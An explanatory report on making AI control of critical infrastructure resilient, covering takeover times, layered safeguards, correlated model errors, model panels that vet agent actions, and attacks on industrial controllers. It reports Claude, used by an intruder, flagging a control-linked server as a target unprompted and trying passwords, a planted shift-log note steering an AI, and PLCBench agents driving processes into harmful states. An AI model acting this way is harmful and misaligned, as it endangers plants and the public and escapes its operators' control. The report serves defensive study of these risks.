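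On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, some of which blocked emergency crews.

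The human fallback had enough capacity for ordinary days, when the cars' requests for help are spread out. Suppose 30 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute. There is hardly any wait at 50 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes ten minutes to reach a person. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could interrupt the link to the remote workers while increasing demand for them.

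Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedy was partly in software, however. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also leaves more decisions to the AI in conditions that its designers once thought uncertain enough to need a second opinion.

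Clearing the streets was difficult too. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. Some robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that particular cars may have to be moved first, which is hard for a company that handles each car separately. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) says Waymo and the city agree that the cars rely too much on emergency crews to move them. A safety analysis of one car would probably have missed all of these problems, because other drivers can steer around a single stopped car.

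### Can a person take over in time?

Most experiments on human takeover concern cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people ride in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds for people watching the road and 6.1 for people who were reading. The slowest person would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over, so a system that allowed only the median time would not have given that person long enough.

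People take over from automation faster when the situation is urgent. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, many of them with urgent situations, and found an average take-over time of 2.7 seconds. But drivers need longer to regain full control than to touch the wheel. *"Take over!"* (Gold and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle, and found that drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but worse. In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after an unexpected handover. They did better when handovers came at regular intervals, which is some support for practising them.

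A reactor operator has more to work out than a driver, who can see the road. She has to learn from a screen that the AI has failed, what state it has left the vessel in, and which of her own instruments to trust. The plant should not depend on her when she has only two minutes to respond. She is a much better fallback when feed accumulates slowly, because she then has hours.

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover from automation to pilots can go. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, as designed. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the pilots raised the nose, stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

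In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the hardest cases, the ones it cannot handle, while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested which skills fade by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of chemical plant operators, they need more practice at diagnosing problems than at turning valves.

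A failure can also set off more alarms than an operator can handle. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds, according to HSE. Widely used guidance from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, suggests no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. When an AI fails, the control system should therefore show one alarm that names the failure and the action the operator should take, and hold back the alarms that merely follow from that failure.

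### Could the plant run by hand?

The *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, from a company that sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial practitioners whether critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that only 15 percent said they were fully capable. Another 34 percent said partially, and 40 percent did not know. The uncertainty of that 40 percent may be the most worrying result, since operators can plan around a weakness they know about.

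Forty-eight hours is a modest target. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in 42 percent of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the facility or system was down for more than a week.

SANS also surveyed senior security executives, and every one who answered expected production to continue if the company's office computers were fully compromised. SANS does not say how many executives there were. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the executives were answering an easier question, since a plant can lose its office network and keep its control system. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools.

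The survey question also described a worse failure than the loss of an AI would usually be. If the reactor's AI fails but the PID loops still work, nobody has to turn valves by hand. The 15 percent figure applies more directly to a plant that has removed its conventional controls, or that runs them on the same computers as the AI. Some sectors also seem better prepared. In a separate survey of water facilities, SANS found that 61 percent had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually.

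### Keeping the fallback usable

A fallback degrades when nobody uses it. Valves seize, PID settings stop suiting the process as engineers change it, and the operators who remember the old routine retire. In the 2026 survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Only 29 percent tested their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 percent had never formally tested them.

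In discussion exercises, staff talk through an imagined incident. These are the cheapest drills, and SANS recommends one every quarter. They reveal missing phone numbers and unclear authority, such as the doubt at Yokkaichi about who was allowed to stop the AI. However, Zorz reports that 83 percent of the executives' exercises required IT security staff to attend, and only 58 percent required plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the process.

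Fault injection, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose and check whether the fallback works, tests the equipment as well. At the reactor, they could begin on a simulator by freezing the AI, feeding it a stuck temperature reading or delaying its messages by a minute. They could then repeat the milder faults on the real vessel, first filled with water and later during a quiet production run with the temperature switch active. For each fault, they would record how long detection took, how far the temperature rose and whether the operators correctly identified the cause. Some tests should be unannounced and at night, because a crew expecting a failure will respond faster than usual.

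It takes about 30 successful handovers in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in ten fails. At one test a month, that is two and a half years, and showing that fewer than one in a hundred fails would take 25 years. Automatic handovers can be tested much more often on a simulator or an idle reactor, but tests with people accumulate slowly, which is another reason to claim little reliability for the operator.

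The plant can also run without the AI at regular intervals. This keeps the staff in practice and the conventional controls tuned, and it shows whether those controls can still run the plant. The plant loses only a little of the AI's benefit. If an AI saves 40 percent of the steam, as at Yokkaichi, and the plant switches it off one day in 20, the average saving falls to 38 percent.

Some evidence suggests that preparation speeds recovery. Among organisations that test every year and include control systems in their recovery plans, 46 percent expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. These figures are expectations, and well-run companies may both test more and recover faster for other reasons. Hinton cites a finding by Cohesity, a data security company, that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

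### Who should pay for resilience?

In their December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues propose that businesses and the US federal and state governments build resilience into AI for critical infrastructure now, using practices that have reduced the risks of earlier technologies. Their main argument for acting now is that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences ever since. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course and to replace workers as it spreads, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

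They also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, while the networks that supply these increasingly need AI. If a grid operator can restart the grid only with the help of an AI in a data centre, and the data centre has no power until the grid restarts, neither will recover. So at least one way of restarting the grid has to work without the AI.

The timing argument is convincing for physical equipment. A bypass pipe or a hand-operated valve is cheap to include in a new plant and expensive to add to a running one, and a conventional controller or a tank of cooling water is useful whichever AI model the plant installs next. A plant that has dismissed its experienced operators may also need years to train replacements. The argument is weaker for rules about the AI models themselves, which change so quickly that a requirement written today may soon be out of date.

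Pendleton and colleagues think AI investment has enough momentum to cover the cost. But much of that money goes to a few large AI companies, whereas a water utility has to pay for its own spare controllers, drills and staff. A small utility that cannot afford a working fallback could reasonably decide to use AI only for advice and not let it control its pumps. Otherwise, either its customers bear the risk or the public pays for the fallback. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, some of which concern resilience during disruption.

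## How safe is the whole design, and when do its layers fail together?

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will get past every safeguard. They start with how often something happens that could cause the accident, then multiply by the chance that each protection layer fails. To count as a layer, a device or action must be able to stop the accident by itself, and must not depend on the other layers or on whatever started the accident. If the layers are not actually independent, the estimate will be wrong, and usually far too low.

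### One burst in a million years

Suppose the reactor's AI causes a dangerous excursion once in 10 years, meaning a rise in temperature that would burst the vessel if nothing stopped it. This is close to the best rate that IEC 61511 lets an owner assume for an ordinary control system. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. The automatic trip fails 1 time in 100. So does the relief valve, which vents the contents into a catch tank. The vessel then bursts at a rate of

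0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or once in a million years. A company with 100 such reactors would expect a burst every 10,000 years.

Now suppose that the AI, the alarm and the trip all use one thermometer, and that 5 percent of excursions begin because it reads low. In those cases the AI overheats the vessel, the alarm stays silent and the trip does nothing, so only the relief valve is left:

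- Excursions from the faulty thermometer: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005 per year
- All other excursions: 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000095 per year

The total burst rate is about one in 20,000 years, roughly fifty times the original. Each layer still works as often as before in the other 95 percent of excursions. If the thermometer caused only one excursion in 1,000, the burst rate would still be double the original.

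The owner might add a fourth layer, such as a program that shuts the feed at 92 °C and fails 1 time in 100. If it reads the same thermometer, the vessel will still burst about once in 20,000 years. Giving the existing trip its own thermometer instead would make the layers more independent and reduce bursts to about once in 690,000 years.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment. If the AI lets twice the normal amount of unreacted material accumulate, the trip at 95 °C comes too late even with a perfect thermometer, and a relief valve sized for the normal amount may be too small. Suppose one excursion in 100 is of this kind, and the vessel will burst unless an operator notices the build-up early. If the operator misses it 1 time in 10, these excursions alone would burst the vessel about once in 10,000 years.

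Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, treats a shared sensor the same way when analysing a petrol tank like the one that overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, England, in December 2005. The gauge that tells staff when to stop filling also triggers the high-level alarm. Chambers does not count the alarm as a layer of protection when a stuck gauge causes the overfill, but counts the alarm and the operator's response as a layer that fails 1 time in 10 when the cause is a human mistake, such as filling the wrong tank.

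Chambers also warns against analysing one cause at a time. None of the example's five causes of overfilling requires more than an extra SIL 1 trip on its own, but together they require SIL 2. The reactor's owner would make the same mistake by counting only excursions caused by the AI, since a failed cooling pump or a wrongly loaded raw material can also start one.

The operator is often the hardest layer to count as independent. HSE (2016) notes that operators both control the process and respond when it goes wrong, so it is hard to show that their response is independent of the cause. HSE also considers the method poorly suited to complex systems, where many failures depend on one another. An AI that reads hundreds of sensors adds this kind of complexity to a plant.

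### Duplicate channels and voting

A designer can make one layer more reliable by duplicating its parts. Suppose the trip's thermometer, wiring and logic form a channel that misses 1 high temperature in 100 and causes a false trip once in 10 years. If either of two such channels can trip the reactor, the trip misses a high temperature only when both fail, but false trips happen twice as often. Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise. The reactor trips when any two of three channels read high, so one bad channel can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

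If the channels failed independently, two of them would miss together only 1 time in 10,000. Engineers correct this figure with the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures whose cause disables the other channels as well. For two channels that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Engineers often assume a β of 1 to 10 percent for hardware. The table uses 5 percent for both missed and false trips, and an assumed repair time of at most a day for a bad channel.

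| Arrangement | Missed trips if independent | Missed trips with β = 5% | False trips with β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once in 10 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | Once in 5 years |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 | Once in 200 years |
| Any one of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Once in 3 or 4 years |

Because some failures have shared causes, adding channels cannot bring the failure rate below βp, or 1 in 2,000. A third channel that can trip the reactor alone therefore adds many false trips and very little safety. The owner would do better to reduce β, for example by using different kinds of sensor in different parts of the vessel. HSE also recommends independent maintenance and test procedures, since if one technician miscalibrates all three thermometers, voting among them will not correct the error.

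For software faults, identical copies have a β of 100 percent, because every copy makes the same mistake on the same input.

### Programs that different people wrote

One remedy is to have separate teams each write a program and let the programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

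The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

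Diversity still helped a good deal. By Knight and Leveson's figures, a program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while two picked at random failed together on about 13. A second program reduced failures about fiftyfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been nearly two thousandfold, so a designer who assumed independence would have overstated the pair's safety by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other problems, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long.

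*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the usual explanation for why different programs fail together, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose two programs never fail on 99 percent of inputs, and each fails 10 percent of the time on the rest. Each program then fails 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one joint failure in a million, but even if the programs fail independently on the hard inputs, the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

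Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that very reliable programs fail independently. Failures of even one such program are so rare that observing them would take too long, and joint failures are rarer still.

N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. How much reliability this adds depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

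### Do AI models make different mistakes?

Different language models mostly do not fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's errors, although they make fewer.

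Newer measurements point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With φ at 0.39, nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and adding more could never take the figure past 2.6. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9 percent of the time. The test was a hard one, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. On questions with clearer answers, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among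 three companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

Average correlation can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2 percent), more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote that selects one of the models' answers can be right on those problems. However, 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure of every model.

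Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they found that pairing different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If two models each approve 10 percent of dangerous commands, that change lowers the rate at which both approve one from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving each model's own error rate, with ρ still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.0 percent. In their experiments, mixing families made little or no consistent difference to how often both models accepted a falsehood.

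Gorbett and colleagues also offer an easy check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An engineer can ask each model about a statement and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, which are the more dangerous cases for a reactor.

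None of these studies involved commands to physical equipment. Two control models that learned from the same simulator could be more alike than two language models, because neither would have learned what the simulator left out.

### Letting a panel of models approve commands

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) propose that a panel of models approve an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Their system is for cloud computing, where an agent might want to delete old backups or open a firewall. Two, four or seven models from different families examine the proposal and the evidence behind it, in different roles such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier proposals need more reviewers and stronger approval, and some roles have a veto. The reviewers cannot make the change themselves; a separate program does so only after checking that the right reviewers signed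 votes for that exact proposal.

He and Yu tested this on 120 dangerous proposals, five times each. A single model reviewing its own proposals approved 18.5 percent, and a panel of identical models did no better, at 21.0 percent. The diverse panel approved 0.3 percent, or about two of the 600 trials, and wrongly rejected 3.1 percent of safe proposals. When He and Yu replaced the specialised roles with generic instructions, dangerous approvals rose to 14.8 percent, so telling each reviewer what to look for seems to matter almost as much as using different models.

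These results look much better than the studies of voting would suggest, partly because a safety panel only has to refuse when some of its reviewers object, rather than find the right answer. Disagreement therefore adds protection, but it also causes some needless refusals. The scenarios may also have been easier than real ones, since He and Yu generated them from templates and wrote the rules for labelling them. In a simulation where the reviewers' failures were perfectly correlated, the panel approved 8.4 percent of dangerous proposals.

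At the reactor, a panel could review changes to temperature targets or recipes. The median delay of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds would be acceptable there, but not for a robot that travels 8 metres in 4 seconds. He and Yu did not test their system on physical equipment, so an owner should at first give a panel little credit in the layer calculation, perhaps no more than an operator, who is assumed to fail 1 time in 10.

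The panel also relies on the same thermometer as the alarm and the trip. If it reads 80 °C when the contents are at 95 °C, every reviewer sees 80 °C and has good reason to approve more heat. Even if the panel caught every other dangerous command, the design with the shared thermometer would still have one burst in about 20,000 years. Adding a reading from a different thermometer would help more than adding an eighth reviewer.

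### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their work began with the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. A second, hard-wired system was so simple that it might have had no design faults. Either system could shut down the reactor.

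Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails when needed, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The chance that the whole system fails when needed is then at most

p_A × p_B

If the simple channel is perfect, the system never fails, so a failure requires both an imperfect simple channel and a failure of the complex one. Littlewood and Rushby's proof assumes the worst about an imperfect simple channel, that it fails every time the complex one does. The system's chance of failure is then the chance that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. These two events are independent if p_A and p_B are known, because the simple channel either has a flaw or does not, regardless of the situation it faces. Hard inputs therefore cannot correlate them as they correlate the failures of two complex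 programs.

The result assumes that either channel can make the plant safe without the other, and that the two share almost nothing. Hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation. A channel also counts as "perfect" only if it always prevents the accident, which is a stricter test than following its specification. By that standard, the reactor's switch at 95 °C is known to be imperfect, because it acts too late when unreacted material has accumulated. The owner could use the result only after ruling that case out, for example with the 20-kilogram feed tank.

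In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same discovery can raise both estimates. If the complex channel fails a test because its designers misunderstood the reactor, the simple channel's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, and use the approximation

C + p_A × p_B

Suppose the feed tank is in place and the plant adds a program that predicts a runaway from the heat balance and trips the reactor early. It fails 1 time in 1,000, which would take about 3,000 realistic tests to support. The engineers see a 1 percent chance that the temperature switch has a design flaw, and set C at 1 in 100,000. The chance that both trips fail is then at most

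0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. With an excursion every 10 years, the two trips would fail to stop one about once in 500,000 years, even without help from the operator or the relief valve. If the engineers reduced the chance of a flaw in the switch to 1 in 10,000, the total would fall only by about half, because C would then account for nearly all of it.

Assessors are right to be cautious about C. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, and an incident that Littlewood and Rushby describe shows why. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate backup device took its own fuel measurements and worked, but a flawed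 rule made another computer discard its warning unless both fuel computers had failed completely.

Later work tries to relax the assumptions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) considers a simple channel that is "quasi-perfect", or very nearly perfect. This seems more realistic, since no test can distinguish a switch that never fails from one that fails once in a billion uses. Another approach is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An engineer who is 95 percent sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 percent sure of the same for p_B, can be 85 percent sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands, though the remaining 15 percent doubt deserves at least as much attention as that failure rate.

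A learned model could serve as the complex channel, but it is a poor candidate for the simple one because it lacks a complete specification, and perfection can't be defined without one.

### The safety case

Numbers like these need justification, and a safety case is a structured argument that provides it. According to Littlewood and Rushby, it begins with claims that name each accident and its tolerable rate. Engineers then collect evidence about the system's design, development and testing, and write an argument that connects the evidence to the claims. A supported claim about one part can serve as evidence for a claim about the whole system.

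For the reactor, the top claim might be that the vessel bursts less than once in 100,000 years. That claim depends on one claim about each layer and another that the layers do not share causes of failure. Writing the argument down exposes unsupported figures, such as the probability of 10⁻¹¹ in the Therac-25's safety analysis. But people who want a plant approved can write a persuasive case for a bad design, so someone with no stake in the result should try to refute it.

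Retraining the AI undermines parts of the case and leaves others intact:

| Claim | Main evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The AI causes at most one excursion in 10 years | About 30 reactor-years without one | Start the count again |
| The operator deals with nine alarms in ten | Drills | Repeat them if the new version leaves less time to respond |
| The trip works 99 times in 100 | About 300 realistic tests | Keep the results, but look for new excursions that the trip cannot stop |
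| The relief valve works 99 times in 100 | Inspections and a sizing calculation | Recalculate the largest build-up the AI could cause |
| The layers share almost no causes of failure | Wiring plans and an analysis of shared faults | Check which sensors the new version uses |
| A panel of models stops most bad commands | Trials with dangerous proposals | Repeat them, because the panel may share the new version's errors |

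Few owners can wait 30 reactor-years after each update, but they can write the safety case so that it holds for a much worse AI. Suppose any new version will cause an excursion every year. With a separate thermometer for the trip, the layer calculation gives one burst in about 69,000 years, which misses the target of 100,000. Improving the trip so that it fails only 1 time in 200 would bring the figure to about 138,000 years. The owner could then retrain the AI without first proving that the new version will cause less than one excursion a year. The owner would still need to repeat the checks on build-up and shared sensors each time, because a new version could invalidate the calculation itself.

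The owner also has to know when a change has happened. Companies can alter the models they provide over the internet, as He and Yu note, and an alteration makes any previously measured failure rate or correlation out of date. A plant that relies on such a model, whether to run the reactor or to review commands, needs a contract that requires the provider to keep the version fixed or give notice before changing it.

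## What if an attacker takes over the AI or the safety system?

The calculation that gave one burst in a million years treats each failure as random. An attacker can arrange the failures, for example by waiting until one protective device is out of service and then disabling the others.

Suppose technicians bypass the reactor's trip for four hours a month to test it. The trip is then out of action about 0.5 percent of the time, so about 1 in 180 accidental excursions would happen during a bypass. An attacker who can read the maintenance schedule can time every excursion to happen during one.

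A shared route into the plant does even more damage to the calculation. Suppose one engineering workstation can reprogram the AI's computer, the alarm and the trip, and there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone who wants to burst the vessel gains control of it. The alarm and the trip will then certainly fail, and only the relief valve is left:

0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 per year

That is one burst in 5,000 years, 200 times the original rate. If the attacker first lets more material accumulate than the relief valve can handle, the rate rises to one burst in 50 years. Nobody can measure the 2 percent, which depends on who wants to attack the plant and how much they have learned about it. It is more useful to ask which protections an attacker could reach by the same route.

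### Points of attack on the reactor

| Point of attack | What could go wrong | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The AI learns to treat a dangerous state as normal | Control over who can alter plant records |
| Model files | Someone substitutes a different model | Digital signatures |
| Sensor readings | The AI responds to a false temperature | Separate wiring and cross-checks |
| Text that a model reads | A planted note in the shift log changes the AI's commands | No route from the text to the actuators |
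| Operator's account | The attacker gives commands and silences alarms as if they were the operator | A second proof of identity, and limits that no account can change |
| Update service | One bad update reaches every reactor | Two signatures and a staged release |
| PLC | The attacker moves the valves directly | Network zones and a physical key |
| Safety system | The trip does not act | A separate network, a physical key and the relief valve |

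Poisoned data, a substituted model, false readings and planted text all work through the AI, so any limits in the PLC still apply to the AI's commands. An attacker who gets into the PLC can bypass the AI and any program that checks its commands. The best-known attacks on industrial equipment targeted the PLC or the safety system directly. A provider that defends only its model, which is all a narrow reading of the legal duties might require, leaves both open to such attacks.

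### Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread partly on USB drives, which let it reach computers with no internet connection. It infected the computers that engineers used to program Siemens PLCs, then altered the PLCs' programs to change the speed of the centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a German control security specialist who analysed the code, found that one version attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. That version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them during the attack, so the process looked normal to the operators. Stuxnet destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges.

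In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware, also called HatMan, against a safety instrumented system at a plant in the Middle East. According to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), they first took over a computer on the safety network. From there, the malware could add its own code to a Triconex safety controller, read and change the controller's memory, and run further programs on it. CISA calls the ability to compromise a safety system this way nearly unprecedented.

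The controllers had a physical key meant to prevent reprogramming, but someone had reportedly left it in the "program" position. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* describes how the safety system detected an error caused by the malware and shut the process down. Without that error, the attackers could have kept control of the automatic shutdown unnoticed, and then caused the danger it was there to prevent. The United States has since charged a member of a Russian state research institute who, according to CISA, FBI and DOE's *TTPs of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector*, helped deploy the Triton malware.

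### Attacks on controllers in 2026

Stuxnet and Triton took expert teams a long time to prepare. The 2026 attacks on American water and energy companies were much cruder, and many worked because the PLCs were directly reachable from the internet.

On 30 July CISA (2026) reported that attackers had locked operators out of water utilities' PLCs by changing the passwords, and had disconnected the devices by changing their network addresses. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run their plants by hand for long periods. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted that month, most commonly through PLCs connected to a cellular modem. The FBI pointed out in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable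 Logic Controllers* (2026) that outside contractors had given several victims similar network set-ups. A method that worked at one site could therefore work at the others, much as one account can endanger a whole fleet of heat pumps.

Some attackers have gone beyond locking people out and tampered with safety controls. Seven US agencies described a campaign by a group linked to Iran in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026, last updated in July). The group disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to operators. At one site it loaded a program that kept the PLC's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits, so an operator could have watched the plant run normally without knowing that the protection was gone. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers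 Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a group that began by defacing operators' screens and now manipulates safety controls.

In August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and CISA, warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory and programs of Siemens PLCs (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*). The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring tools, and their targets included a line of safety controllers. The agencies believe the attackers were mainly exploring plants and practising for later attacks, and they do not attribute any injury or damage to the scripts. They say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to make such tools.

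*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines an intrusion at a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026. The intruder, who had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, asked Anthropic's Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked the office to the control systems, flagged it as an important target without being told to look for one, and tried many passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder entered the control network. Dragos says that it has not yet seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt a plant, and that AI has so far sped up familiar methods without adding new industrial ones.

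The two accounts are compatible, because a script that an expert could already write is still a new danger to a small utility if thousands of other people can now produce it.

### Can an AI agent turn access into physical harm?

An attacker who gets into a PLC must still find out which of its values matter, then overcome control logic that keeps pushing the process back towards normal. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this without help. It connected four commercial PLCs to simulations of four processes, including a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks. Five language models each attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for 240 runs in total.

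Each agent started with the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings. It did not know which communication protocol the PLC used, which stored values controlled which equipment, or how the control program worked. It had an hour and 100 actions to get the process into the harmful state and hold it there for 30 seconds. The researchers judged success from their own records of the simulation, not from the agent's report.

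The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31 percent. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, including at least one run with each combination of PLC and process. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192.

The failures fell into two main groups. In 98 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC, usually because it could not work out how to communicate with it. With two of the four PLCs, only GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ever managed to communicate. Once an agent could read data, it could almost always change something that affected the process, but in 62 runs it did so and could not hold the harmful state for long enough.

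More information made the agents better at that last step. In a matched comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave them extra readings from inside the process, and the share of agents that reached the goal after changing a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 percent. Detailed monitoring data help a plant's engineers for the same reason, so permission to see the data should not automatically include permission to change anything.

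Some of the successes exposed gaps in the protective logic. In the heated vessel, the harmful state began at 130 °C, but the program forced cooling only above 135 °C. Agents held the temperature above 130 °C in 20 of the 36 runs in which they had changed a relevant value. In another process, the protection against a high liquid level adjusted the inlet and drain but not the heater, so agents could keep the vessel both too full and too hot. The example reactor's trip has a similar gap when unreacted material has accumulated. Accidental faults may seldom produce the conditions that these protections miss, but an attacker who gets readings back can search for them.

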